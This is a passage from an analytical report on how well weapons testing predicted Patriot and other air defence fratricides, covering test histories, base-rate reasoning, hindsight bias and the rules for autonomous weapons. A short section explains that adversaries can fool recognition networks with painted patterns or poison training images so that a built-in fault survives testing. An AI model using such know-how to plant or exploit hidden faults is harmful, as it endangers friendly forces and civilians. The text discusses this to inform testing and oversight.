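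In May 2009, six months before the operational test, the Army tested the crews' procedures for build 6.5. Of the 84 critical tasks it tested, it confirmed 19 as written, made minor changes to 19 and rewrote 46. It could not test another 18. The Army also left out the phases in which a unit moves and sustains itself, because it was short of time and money. DOT&E later concluded that the Army had not examined its procedures thoroughly, and that crews therefore went into the operational test with some procedures that made Patriot perform worse.

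In that test, held in 2009 and 2010, Patriot did better than before against some types of threat and worse against others. DOT&E judged that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. Patriot's overall performance against aircraft remained unknown, because the project office had not run the simulations needed to estimate how well the interceptors destroy them.

After the main test, the Army ran a regression test, which checks whether changes to software have broken something that used to work. Representative soldiers did not operate the system in this test. The software was in service by late 2011.

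### Builds 7 and 8: the details become secret

The 2012 test of build 7 again showed better performance against some threats and worse performance against others. DOT&E put the details in a classified report in April 2013, but a problem it described in its public entry for the previous year may help explain the worse results. In developmental testing, Patriot had combined bearings from different batteries less accurately than it should, which makes a target's position less certain.

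Training was again inadequate for complex engagements, this time partly because the Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. The result is therefore a poor measure of whether training had improved since build 6.5, though it may be a fair guide to how a unit performs after losing many of its experienced operators.

More than ten years after the 2003 war, the Army was still working on faults that investigators had linked to the shootdowns. Patriot's build 8 software was meant to improve identification, make Mode 5 work better and reduce false tracks. In the 2015 developmental test, Patriot did not always classify targets correctly, and DOT&E found that its IFF performed worse than in build 7. The new software also sent too many queries. The Army had seen excess queries overload aircraft transponders before the war, so this fault could have caused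 friendly pilots' replies to go missing. The Army changed the software and planned to verify the fix in the operational test.

That test ran from autumn 2016 to November 2017 and included simulated attacks, sustained operations and work with other systems. Patriot hit all five of its live targets. Yet DOT&E found training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in the three previous operational tests. It also mentioned shortfalls in effectiveness but described them only in a classified report. In its final public assessment, DOT&E rated build 8 as comparable to or better than build 7, but with long-standing weaknesses in reliability and training and new problems with how well the equipment suited its operators.

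DOT&E published no specific result for the IFF correction or the effort to reduce false tracks. Its public entries after fiscal 2009 did not mention Patriot engaging the wrong targets. Patriot may have stopped making such mistakes, or DOT&E may have described them only in its classified reports.

Even less is public about the next upgrade. DefenseMirror's *U S Army Starts Yearlong Test of Upgraded PATRIOT System* describes a test with 65 soldiers that began in June 2022. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 report, probably referring to the same test, says testers fed simulated battles into live Patriot batteries, with missile, cyber and electronic attacks at the same time. The report gives no results and does not mention friendly aircraft.

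The upgrade includes a simpler interface so that soldiers can learn the system faster. This should help operators find the right switch, but it may do little to help them judge whether the software has mislabelled a jet, a skill that operators lacked in earlier tests.

### Why the findings stalled

By 2007, tests had largely confirmed the forecast based on the 2003 shootdowns. Whether the Army acted on that forecast depended on how officials classified each finding.

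If testers blamed equipment, the programme manager had to submit what the Army calls a "get well" plan before the Army would release the system to troops. The Army's independent evaluator then monitored progress. If testers blamed training, the finding went to the command that runs the Army's schools and the commands that train its units, but none of them had to reply. According to Hawley, the evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan from these commands, and apparently only the Army's operations staff did.

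Suppose the software drops the friendly label from a jet, and an operator fires at it without noticing the change. If testers record a software fault, someone has to plan a repair, but if they record a training problem, the release can go ahead without anyone having to act. Hawley found in older test reports that officials usually recorded a training problem. Test planners encouraged this by treating soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's own performance.

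Conditional release made delay easier, because it lets the Army issue equipment on the promise that remaining problems will be fixed later. Hawley wrote that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support such a release for build 6, even though the Army had not yet acted on similar problems from earlier tests and the war. The build 6 test had given a usable warning, but the officials seeking release played it down and mostly ignored the crews' difficulties in their request.

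Hawley's explanation is incomplete, because some equipment problems lasted just as long. In build 6's developmental test, a battery averaged 7.8 hours between critical failures, short of the required 21, mainly because of its radar. The unit did better in the operational test that followed, but Patriot missed its reliability requirement again with builds 6.5 and 7, and apparently with build 8.

Money and deadlines explain much of this. A formal repair plan is useful only if the repairs are funded. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* reported that there was no funding to fix either the radar or the training before the next operational test. Managers had accepted the risk that these problems would harm the test's results.

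The Army quickly fixed a simpler fault in 2020. That February, two Patriot interceptors missed their target because of an error in a new process for updating their software. Laboratory tests before the flight had not revealed the error because they used a different update process. DOT&E reported that the Army corrected the process, changed its ground tests to catch similar errors, and intercepted a target that October.

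### What the Army corrected

DOT&E repeated its unresolved recommendations from year to year, so readers can trace some of them from the first warning to a correction.

| Recommendation | First raised in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Get more simulators, to test several batteries together | Fiscal 2004 | Army used two in the 2009–10 test |
| Test during joint exercises with many types of aircraft | Fiscal 2004 | Still open in fiscal 2017 |
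| Model IFF and jamming in the simulators | Fiscal 2006 | Open in fiscal 2012, off the list a year later |
| Fly a test against an anti-radiation missile target | Fiscal 2007 | Targets failed in December 2007; still open in fiscal 2017 |
| Improve operators' training | Fiscal 2010 | Still open in fiscal 2017 |
| Use representative soldiers in regression tests | Fiscal 2011 | Open in fiscal 2012, off the list a year later |

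By fiscal 2013, DOT&E counted 14 of 21 recommendations as satisfied. By fiscal 2017, it counted 15 of 25. The one newly satisfied recommendation concerned data on an interceptor's warhead, so by this measure the Army made almost no progress on identification or training in those years. DOT&E's fiscal 2018 entry lists only a new recommendation and gives no status for the old ones, so it doesn't show whether the Army carried them out.

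The Army did the most to improve its means of testing. This seems to have helped, since ground tests with mostly simulated targets revealed build 8's IFF fault before the operational test began. But a better simulator only makes faults easier to find. The Army also waited at least six years to add IFF to its simulators, and it tested builds 6.5 and 7 during that time.

It also tried to improve training. After the build 6 test, Hawley's team and the air defence school demonstrated new methods with one battalion, using a simulator and emphasising judgement over drills. Hawley called this a tentative first step. DOT&E's verdict on training stayed the same through the next three builds, so either the new methods did not spread or they failed to keep up with a more complicated system.

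### The new command system and radar

The Army has since made a larger change to its command arrangements by introducing the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS). It links Patriot's radars and launchers with other air defence radars, so that crews share one picture of the sky. In principle, this removes the isolation that the Defense Science Board criticised after the 2003 war.

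The first operational test of IBCS, from March to May 2016, showed several of the old problems in the new software. During most of the sustained operations phase, the screens displayed multiple false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying. DOT&E also found that IBCS could not work effectively over Link 16 and sometimes displayed two tracks for one object. Soldiers could not coordinate properly with the people authorised to identify targets and approve engagements. Replacing Patriot's command system had evidently not eliminated these weaknesses.

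This time officials acted on the warning. DOT&E thought the system was too immature for a production decision, but the Army had gone ahead with the test meant to support one. The faults were in equipment, and officials had not yet made the production decision, so they could still withhold it. In August 2016, three months before the planned date, they put it on hold until the contractor corrected the software.

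IBCS had its full operational test between August 2021 and October 2022. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* called the testing adequate but did not give the results, which are in a classified report. In April 2023 the programme received approval for full-rate production and conditional release to a test battalion in the United States. The following year, DOT&E was still asking the Army to finish the corrections and show that they worked.

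Soldiers using IBCS intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles in a follow-on test in October 2025 (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). Both targets represented threats, so the test provides no evidence about fratricide.

The Army is also replacing Patriot's unreliable radar, and tested three prototypes of the new one between July and December 2024. In *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*, published in March 2026, DOT&E judged the radar "not currently suitable" because of its low reliability and the time crews needed to set it up and pack it away. DOT&E also rejected the accreditation of the simulation used in the test, so it could not assess how well the radar would work against ballistic missiles or survive anti-radiation missiles.

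The Army nevertheless planned to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal 2027 under an urgent release. The test meant to support this deployment would leave out cybersecurity, among other things, and would not use radars representative of the production version. DOT&E wanted a full operational test of production radars before the full-rate production decision, which the Army had postponed until late fiscal 2028.

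## What investigations after a failure can establish

DOT&E's recent warnings about air defence concern unreliable radars, poorly trained crews and simulations that do not match reality. How much these warnings should worry a commander depends on how often similar ones were followed by a real failure. Retrospective calibration checks how well past warnings matched later failures by sorting weapons into four groups, according to whether testers warned about them and whether they later failed.

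| | The weapon later failed in use | It did not fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests gave a warning** | Warning borne out | False alarm, or a warning that someone acted on |
| **Tests gave no warning** | Surprise | Correct all-clear |

Accident investigations mainly fill the top left cell, for systems that failed after a warning. Investigators start from a failure and search old files for warnings, which they often find. The right-hand column, for systems that did not fail, is left out because nobody appoints a board of inquiry for a weapon that has worked.

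### When every failure had a warning

Investigators who read only the test reports of systems that failed cannot tell whether a warning in those reports predicts failure. Suppose an army has 40 air defence systems, ten of which have shot down a friendly aircraft (the numbers are invented). An investigator finds a warning about identification in the test reports for all ten. If the reports for the other 30 contain the same warning, it does not distinguish the systems that shot down a friendly aircraft from those that did not.

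The likelihood ratio measures what a warning is worth:

likelihood ratio = share of failed systems that had a warning / share of other systems that had one

The likelihood ratio here is (10/10) / (30/30) = 1. A system picked at random has a 25 per cent chance of being one of the ten that failed, whether or not we know that testers warned about it.

Now suppose that testers warned about only eight of the ten systems that failed, and about six of the other 30.

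| | Warnings before every failure | Warnings before most failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failed systems with a warning | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Other systems with a warning | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of failure, given a warning | 10 of 40, or 25 per cent | 8 of 14, or 57 per cent |
| Chance of failure, given no warning | Cannot be calculated | 2 of 26, or 8 per cent |

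The second group of testers missed two failures, but a commander learns much more from their reports.

Real warnings can be too common to help much in predicting failures. In the nine years before fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged only 53 per cent of the weapons it assessed to be effective. Even if every weapon that later failed badly came from the other 47 per cent, a poor verdict would multiply the risk of such a failure by only about 2.1 (1/0.47), for example from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

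More specific warnings can be better evidence that a weapon will fail, because fewer weapons receive them. If testers saw software mistake friendly jets for missiles in half of the systems that later shot down a friendly jet, but in only 5 per cent of the others, the mistake would be 10 times as common in the systems that went on to fail.

Patriot belongs partly in the right-hand column. DOT&E found training inadequate in four operational tests after 2003, yet the public record contains no case of an American Patriot shooting down a friendly jet since then. The warnings may have been false alarms, or stricter firing rules may have protected pilots. The batteries may also have seldom faced a sky as crowded as Iraq's in 2003, in which case the lack of shootdowns is little evidence of whether the warnings were right.

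### What the records leave out

Armed forces count the aircraft they lose but rarely publish how often an air defence crew tracked a friendly aircraft and correctly did not fire. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. It does not give the number of friendly flights that passed safely, so readers cannot use it to calculate a failure rate for any air defence system.

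Secrecy can also distort the comparison, because an investigation may reveal warnings that would have stayed secret if the system had not failed. Suppose that testers warn about half of the systems that later fail and half of those that do not, and keep half of the warnings secret. If investigators then publish every warning about the failed systems, a researcher using public sources will see warnings for 50 per cent of the failed systems and 25 per cent of the others. Warnings will appear to be twice as common for failed systems, even though they do not predict failure.

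The public knows about the Gettysburg's recurring identification friend-or-foe (IFF) faults because investigators interviewed its sailors after the shootdown. Many other Navy warships presumably had the same faults, but no comparable interviews with their crews are public.

A warning can also look false because it prevented the failure. In the second example above, suppose the army had used the eight correct warnings to repair four of the systems before they failed. Six systems would have failed instead of ten, four of them after a warning, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to about 2.3, even though the testers had done the same work. When the Army's new command system, IBCS, displayed false tracks in 2016, officials paused production. If IBCS never causes a shootdown, a simple count will include that warning as a false alarm.

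Changes made after an accident cause a similar problem, because a failure rate that combines the years before and after them does not describe any one version of the system. Commanders altered Patriot's firing rules twice within weeks in 2003, and the Army later added a setting that requires an operator's consent for each shot. Kuwait's military announced "joint technical measures" after a shootdown in March 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, but did not explain them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how comparable Kuwait's later record is with its earlier one.

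There are also few failures to study. Even in the invented example with 40 systems, the ratio of 4 has a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 8.7. Real cases are fewer and often related. The three Patriot incidents of 2003 involved similar equipment in the same war, so they provide less information than three unrelated failures would.

### Hindsight

People who know how something ended tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on this in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted it as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. On average, those who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21 per cent. Those told that the British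 had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 per cent, and those told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent.

In further experiments, participants who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without being told it, and how much other people had known. An inquiry may therefore conclude that a shootdown was more likely than not, even though its members would have put the chance at one in three beforehand.

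Later research mostly supports hindsight bias but leaves its size uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, estimates averaged 61 per cent when researchers asked for a hindsight judgement and 50 per cent when they asked for a foresight one. Participants who gave the hindsight judgement first still lowered their estimates when asked for foresight, so people may be able to put an outcome aside to some extent. An inquiry could easily ask its members for both judgements.

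*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, but remembered their own predictions as more accurate than they had been. Such memory errors are a reason for caution about Richard Young's account of the South African gun trials, which he gave more than ten years later and after a fatal accident. Hawley's 1992 paper on Patriot is better evidence because hindsight could not alter its text. But the specialist who later praised its accuracy may have read more into it than a reader in 1992 would have.

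The bias also affects how officials prepare for the next failure. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns of "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future". Officials who think the last accident was easy to foresee may expect to foresee the next one too.

### How the choice of cases changes the answer

The number of incidents that followed a test or exercise that had shown the same type of failure depends on which of these eleven a researcher includes: the Vincennes, the El Paso, Dhahran, the Jarrett, the Yuugiri, the three Patriot incidents of 2003, Lohatlha, PS752 and the Gettysburg.

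| Incidents included | Number | With an earlier test warning |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot or Aegis shot down a friendly jet, since 2000 | 3 | 3 |
| Weapon reportedly in automatic mode | 3 | 2 |
| All eleven | 11 | 4 |

The middle row contains the Jarrett, the F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar and, according to Hawley, the F/A-18 over Iraq. The last figure rises to 7 if a researcher also counts warnings from operations and from accidents in other countries. Without getting any facts wrong, one writer could therefore report that tests foreshadowed every failure, and another that they foreshadowed about a third. Neither report would cover weapons that did not fail.

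The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in which all six crew members survived, shows how easily a case can be misclassified. In its first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. Many readers took this to mean a ground-based missile battery, although the statement did not specify one.

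Some commentators drew lessons almost at once. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026), published the next day, listed "autonomous engagement under cognitive overload" among the failures. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said a Kuwaiti Patriot was generally accepted to be responsible, though it also mentioned reports that it was a fighter.

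People familiar with the episode told Air & Space Forces Magazine on 3 March that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. TWZ (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles. The Journal's three sources knew only the initial findings, but the physical evidence is consistent with their account. One of the downed jets had lost its tail fins and everyone survived, which suggests small missiles fired from behind.

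The final finding does not appear to be public. In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), which covered an earlier version of the Congressional Research Service list, stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired. The list's October version cites only Central Command and does not identify who fired. In December, the Associated Press still blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). A crewed fighter is the most likely explanation, but neither government seems to have confirmed it.

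A researcher who entered the case on 2 March as a Patriot failure, and counted aircraft instead of incidents, would have raised the number of jets in the top row from three to six. All six would have seemed to confirm earlier test warnings. If a pilot fired the missiles, the three added jets do not confirm those warnings.

An explosion in Bahrain a week later is just as hard to classify. Bahrain and the United States first blamed an Iranian drone (Dawn, 2026, *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds*), but Bahrain's government acknowledged on 21 March that a Patriot had been involved (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Bahrain cites Patriot interception March 9 Iranian drone incident*). Lewis and colleagues thought it most plausible that the battery had fired two interceptors at one target and the second had malfunctioned, though they also considered a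 false radar return. Live-fire tests might have given warning of a malfunction, whereas a false return is more likely to appear in an exercise with many radars, so we can't tell which tests should have predicted the explosion until its cause is settled.

None of the public accounts of these incidents, or of the loss of an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, documents a weapon firing in automatic mode. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". So far, 2026 has added no confirmed case to the middle row of the table.

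### Unforeseeable or neglected?

People who study these accidents disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. In such systems, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow thought extra safeguards could make matters worse, because they add more parts that can interact.

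Scott Sagan applied normal accident theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added that organisations learn little from close calls, partly because officials have reputations to protect. Paul Scharre, in *Army of None* (2018), extended the argument to autonomous weapons and used the Patriot shootdowns as an example. On this view, testing makes accidents rarer but cannot find every dangerous combination.

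Two of the cases fit Perrow's point about safeguards well. According to Skeel, an incomplete improvement to the software made the clock error at Dhahran dangerous. According to Hawley, launchers were put on standby in Iraq in 2003 to prevent a second shootdown, and this helped to cause the second shootdown. The Gettysburg also had several safeguards. The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute, notes that all the ships and aircraft involved had Mode 5 IFF and Link 16.

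Coyle, Cirincione and Hawley held that Patriot's decisive faults were known and that officials neglected them. Coyle blamed the low priority given to preventing friendly fire, while Cirincione blamed the failure to stand Patriot down after the Tornado was lost. Hawley had the most detailed evidence, from prewar test reports and the 2006 test.

Critics of Perrow have made the same kind of argument about his main example, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out that a similar sequence of events had begun at another American reactor 18 months earlier. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned about it, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

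The argument that neglect contributed to the accident is convincing for the Tornado. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and tightening them would probably have saved the aircraft, whatever had gone wrong with its transponder. The argument is also convincing for Dhahran, where the Army already had the Israeli data. Correcting one known problem would have been enough to prevent each accident, even if nobody had foreseen the whole chain of events.

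The F/A-18 shot down over Iraq is harder to reconcile with this view. Interference between radars may have created the false track, and no published pre-war test had identified that cause. Following Cirincione's advice would still have saved the jet, but it would have left troops exposed to Iraqi missiles. The Gettysburg case partly fits the view. Sailors had already seen friendly labels go missing, but the helicopter landing, the change of watch and the faulty radar plane happened to coincide that night.

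The shootdown of Flight PS752 fits neither view well. A misaligned radar is a simple fault that the unit could have noticed, but there is no public evidence that anyone had warned the unit about it.

Both views also have difficulty accounting for the weapons that did not fail. In fiscal 2017, ten of DOT&E's 25 recommendations on Patriot were still open. If leaving one of them open had led to a shootdown, investigators would have correctly called it a neglected warning. But a manager with money for only three of the ten would not have known in advance which one it would be. Perrow's theory predicts that accidents will happen sooner or later, so a decade without one does not count against it.

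Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury revealed about air and missile defense* explains the Kuwait shootdown with a general theory instead of evidence. It calls the shootdown "not operator error" and blames a command structure in which each country saw only its own picture of the sky. That may turn out to be right, but if a fighter pilot fired three missiles at three F-15Es without checking what they were, operator error would be a large part of the explanation.

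The two views are similar on why warnings go unheeded. Sagan describes organisations that avoid learning from close calls, and Hawley describes training problems that no command was required to address. They differ mainly on what to do next. If the faults are known, the Army should spend its money fixing them. If the next accident will come from a combination that nobody has listed, it should spend more on limits that work whatever the cause, such as zones in which batteries cannot fire.

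### A better study

Researchers could learn more by reading the test reports before they look at what happened to the weapons. They could start with every version of every air defence system in DOT&E's annual reports, including those that never made the news. POGO's archive covers 25 years of these reports.

One team would record which type of failure each report warned about, whether it gave a rate or named the circumstances, and whether it attributed the failure to the equipment or the crew. Two people would read each report independently, with names and dates removed, to test whether they agree on what counts as a warning. Many specialists would recognise the Patriot system even without those details, so the readers should come from outside the field. The team would publish its results before anyone compared them with later failures.

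A second team, which had not seen those results, would collect the failures. Shootdowns are rare, so it should also count mistaken identifications in exercises and operations that ended without a shot. It would need the number of friendly flights each system had tracked, and it would start a new record whenever the software or the firing rules changed. The team would analyse incidents with a disputed cause, such as the one in Bahrain, once under each explanation.

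In December 2026 the Pentagon replaced the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", as Toropin reported, so searching only for the old term would make such accidents seem to decline.

The study could also measure hindsight bias. A third team would read the same test reports after learning which weapons had failed. If it found warnings in 80 per cent of the reports on failed weapons, and the first team had found them in 50 per cent, knowledge of the outcome would probably account for most of the difference.

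Secrecy is the largest obstacle, because DOT&E has put many of its most specific findings on Patriot and Aegis in classified reports. GAO has staff with security clearances, so it could run the study on the full reports and publish only the totals in the four cells.

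## Forecasting failures of newer autonomous weapons

Even a complete study of past failures would mostly cover weapons that follow written rules. Patriot's engineers, for example, decided which flight profiles should mark a track as a missile. Some newer weapons instead recognise targets using software trained on thousands of examples. Such software can guide attack drones, including loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, and can help counter-drone defences tell a hostile drone from a bird.

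In a policy paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that this software is a bigger change than autonomy, because Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx have been able to select and engage targets for decades. A forecaster therefore needs to know which lessons from those systems still apply.

### Which lessons carry over

To train recognition software, people label many images ("tank", "lorry", "bird"). A program called a neural network then adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so there is no written rule to look up afterwards.

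After the loss of the Tornado, the British inquiry could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles and explain how to narrow them. If a neural network mistakes a friendly helicopter for a hostile drone, engineers can replay the image and reproduce the mistake, but they usually can't find a line of code to correct. Instead, they add more pictures of helicopters to the training data, retrain the network and test whether that helped.

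Failures of older systems can also be hard to trace after the event, so they differ less from those of newer systems than the policy paper suggests. The false track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, for example, still has no firm public explanation. Written rules are easy to inspect, but their effects can be hard to trace once several radars and crews are involved.

| Lesson from older systems | Does it apply to learned recognition? | Reason |
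|---|---|---|
| Identification is harder than detection | Yes | Both sides may use the same type of tank or drone |
| Crowded airspace raises the risk | Yes, perhaps more | Small friendly drones may carry no IFF transponder |
| Crews come to trust the labels | Yes | A network rarely gives a reason that a crew could check |
| Connected systems can lose a friendly label | Yes | The labels travel over similar data links |
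| Investigators can trace a fault to a written rule | Mostly no | The network has no written rule for recognising a target |
| Software stays the same between major tests | Often no | Engineers may retrain a network every few weeks |

The crew's role changes most for attack drones that fly beyond radio contact. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a drone that needs instructions becomes useless when an enemy jams its radio. But nobody can call off a mistaken attack once contact is lost, so all protection against one has to come from the software and limits set before launch.

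### Why accuracy on a test set may not last

Engineers keep some of the labelled images out of training and use them as a test set. The network's accuracy is the share of these test images that it labels correctly. This is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new images of the same kind, but it may not hold in war for several reasons.

The test may have been too easy because it included vehicles the network was trained on. Suppose 20,000 video frames show only 100 vehicles. If engineers divide the frames at random, the same vehicles will appear in both the training and test sets, and the network can score well by memorising them. Engineers should put all the frames of a given vehicle in the same set. Even then, the test covers only a few dozen vehicles, although it contains thousands of frames.

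Backgrounds also change. Suppose the test set has 9,000 desert images, of which the network gets 98 per cent right, and 1,000 forest images, of which it gets 70 per cent right. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 per cent

In a forested country it would be 70 per cent, even with the same software. Something similar happened to Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maven's training images came from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia invaded, so satellite images of Ukraine had to be added to the training data. The group took this account from a podcast and gives no accuracy figures, so it illustrates the type of failure without showing how large it was.

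Rare objects cause a different problem. Suppose a network recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a test set with equal numbers of each, 98 per cent of its tank reports are correct. Now suppose it watches a region where only 100 of 100,000 vehicles are tanks:

correct reports: 100 × 0.95 = 95

false reports: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Fewer than 5 per cent of the network's tank reports are now correct. Overall accuracy can also be high when the network always misidentifies a rare type of object. If 10 of 10,000 test images show ambulances and the network labels all 10 as military lorries, those errors lower its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

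An enemy will also try to deceive the network. Researchers have made image-recognition software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by sticking pieces of tape on the sign. Testers usually sample images at random, whereas an enemy searches for an image that the network gets wrong and then uses it repeatedly. A network that fails on one image in 10,000 would do very well in a random test, but an enemy who found a pattern that causes the failure could paint it on every vehicle. An enemy might also tamper with the training images to build in a fault. If the test images came from the same source, the network could still pass its test.

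Older systems can also be deceived, as when the USS Jarrett's gun fired at chaff. But engineers can read a written rule and work out some of the ways to fool it, while a weakness in a network may go unnoticed until someone finds an image that triggers it.

Retraining can make a system fail on cases it previously got right. Suppose the old version labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and the new one 9,600. The new version may have corrected 200 mistakes and made 100 new ones. If all 100 new mistakes are on images of friendly helicopters, the new version is more dangerous despite its higher score.

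Engineers can also retrain a system faster than testers can evaluate it. If they retrain it every three weeks and an operational test takes six months to plan, run and report, the tested software is at least eight versions old when the report comes out. Patriot's operational tests after 2003 were two to four years apart, which left time to read each report before the next version arrived.

### What recent tests and combat have shown

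The best public evidence is on counter-drone defences, though much of it concerns systems that people operate. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) examined Pentagon spending and two recent campaigns in the Middle East, and ran a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan.

One group of analysts concluded that the Pentagon's tests create false confidence in prototypes. Testers often use unrealistic copies of enemy drones, and their tests of electromagnetic weapons don't reproduce combat conditions closely enough. For example, a jammer that cuts a hobby drone's radio link may do nothing to a drone that flies a stored route without one. Some defences compare a drone's sound with a library of known eng ​sounds, so a copy with a different engine from the real drone would be a poor test of them.

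This flaw in the tests does not show that any particular system failed. Evidence of failure comes from combat. On 17 and 18 October 2023, militias sent five drones against three bases used by American forces in Iraq and Syria. The defenders stopped three. The other two caused injuries, including one that was damaged but still got through at al-Asad in Iraq.

Two failures in five attempts is a rate of 40 per cent, but with so few attempts the 95 per cent interval runs from 5 to 85 per cent. These were also the first attacks of a campaign that surprised American forces, and the defenders stopped most of the drones and missiles that followed. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a prepared crew would do, and no evidence about learned recognition.

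They also cover only missed threats, not mistaken shots at friendly drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that fire-control radars detect small, slow drones only at short range and can give false alarms because of clutter. A realistic test would need to include birds, friendly drones and accurate copies of enemy drones together.

Much less is public about attack drones and autonomous boats. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons it has reviewed under its autonomy policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions targeting errors in the 2026 war against Iran, in which planners used Maven, but does not show that the software caused them. Analysts and commanders also took part in the targeting decisions, so the errors can't yet count as failures of learned recognition.

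### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition even though a person can stop it. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous.

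Both kinds must go through realistic developmental and operational tests, including against an enemy who adapts, however the Pentagon buys the weapon and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. The requirement therefore covers the many fast-track programmes missing from DOT&E's oversight list, but for those the military service largely checks its own work.

The directive addresses several problems with learned recognition. Testers must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the first operational test, any further changes must be tested to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing. If this duty had applied to Patriot in 1991, someone should have noticed that batteries were running for days instead of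 hours.

The directive does not say how low the failure rate must be. It assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum standards of risk and reliability, and otherwise requires "sufficient confidence". In a commentary for CNAS, a Washington research institute, Paul Scharre (2023) noted that the previous version used the stronger word "ensure". The new wording is more realistic, because no affordable test can ensure that a rare failure won't happen. But it also lets officials decide that a few dozen successful trials are enough.

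Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The main exception is for operator-supervised defensive systems that engage equipment rather than people and protect a crewed base, vehicle or ship from a sudden or overwhelming attack. Similar systems that protect drones and uncrewed vessels are also exempt. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx appear to qualify in their usual roles, and so would most counter-drone guns.

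The exception is reasonable because a slow approval process could leave troops without protection. But whether a weapon qualifies depends on what it is meant to hit, and the Tornado was not an intended target. The exception also rests on the assumption that an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Testers should measure whether a Phalanx crew could do that, because the weapon fires so soon after detecting a target.

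Exempt systems must still meet the testing rules but skip the additional review by senior officials. In that review, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that someone will monitor the weapon in service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in an urgent case. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to report such waivers to Congress, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

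On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the duties described here are those of the 2023 version.

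According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would also extend the rules to software that recommends targets or plans attacks. That would cover tools such as Maven, which influence an attack but don't fire weapons.

### Proposed safeguards

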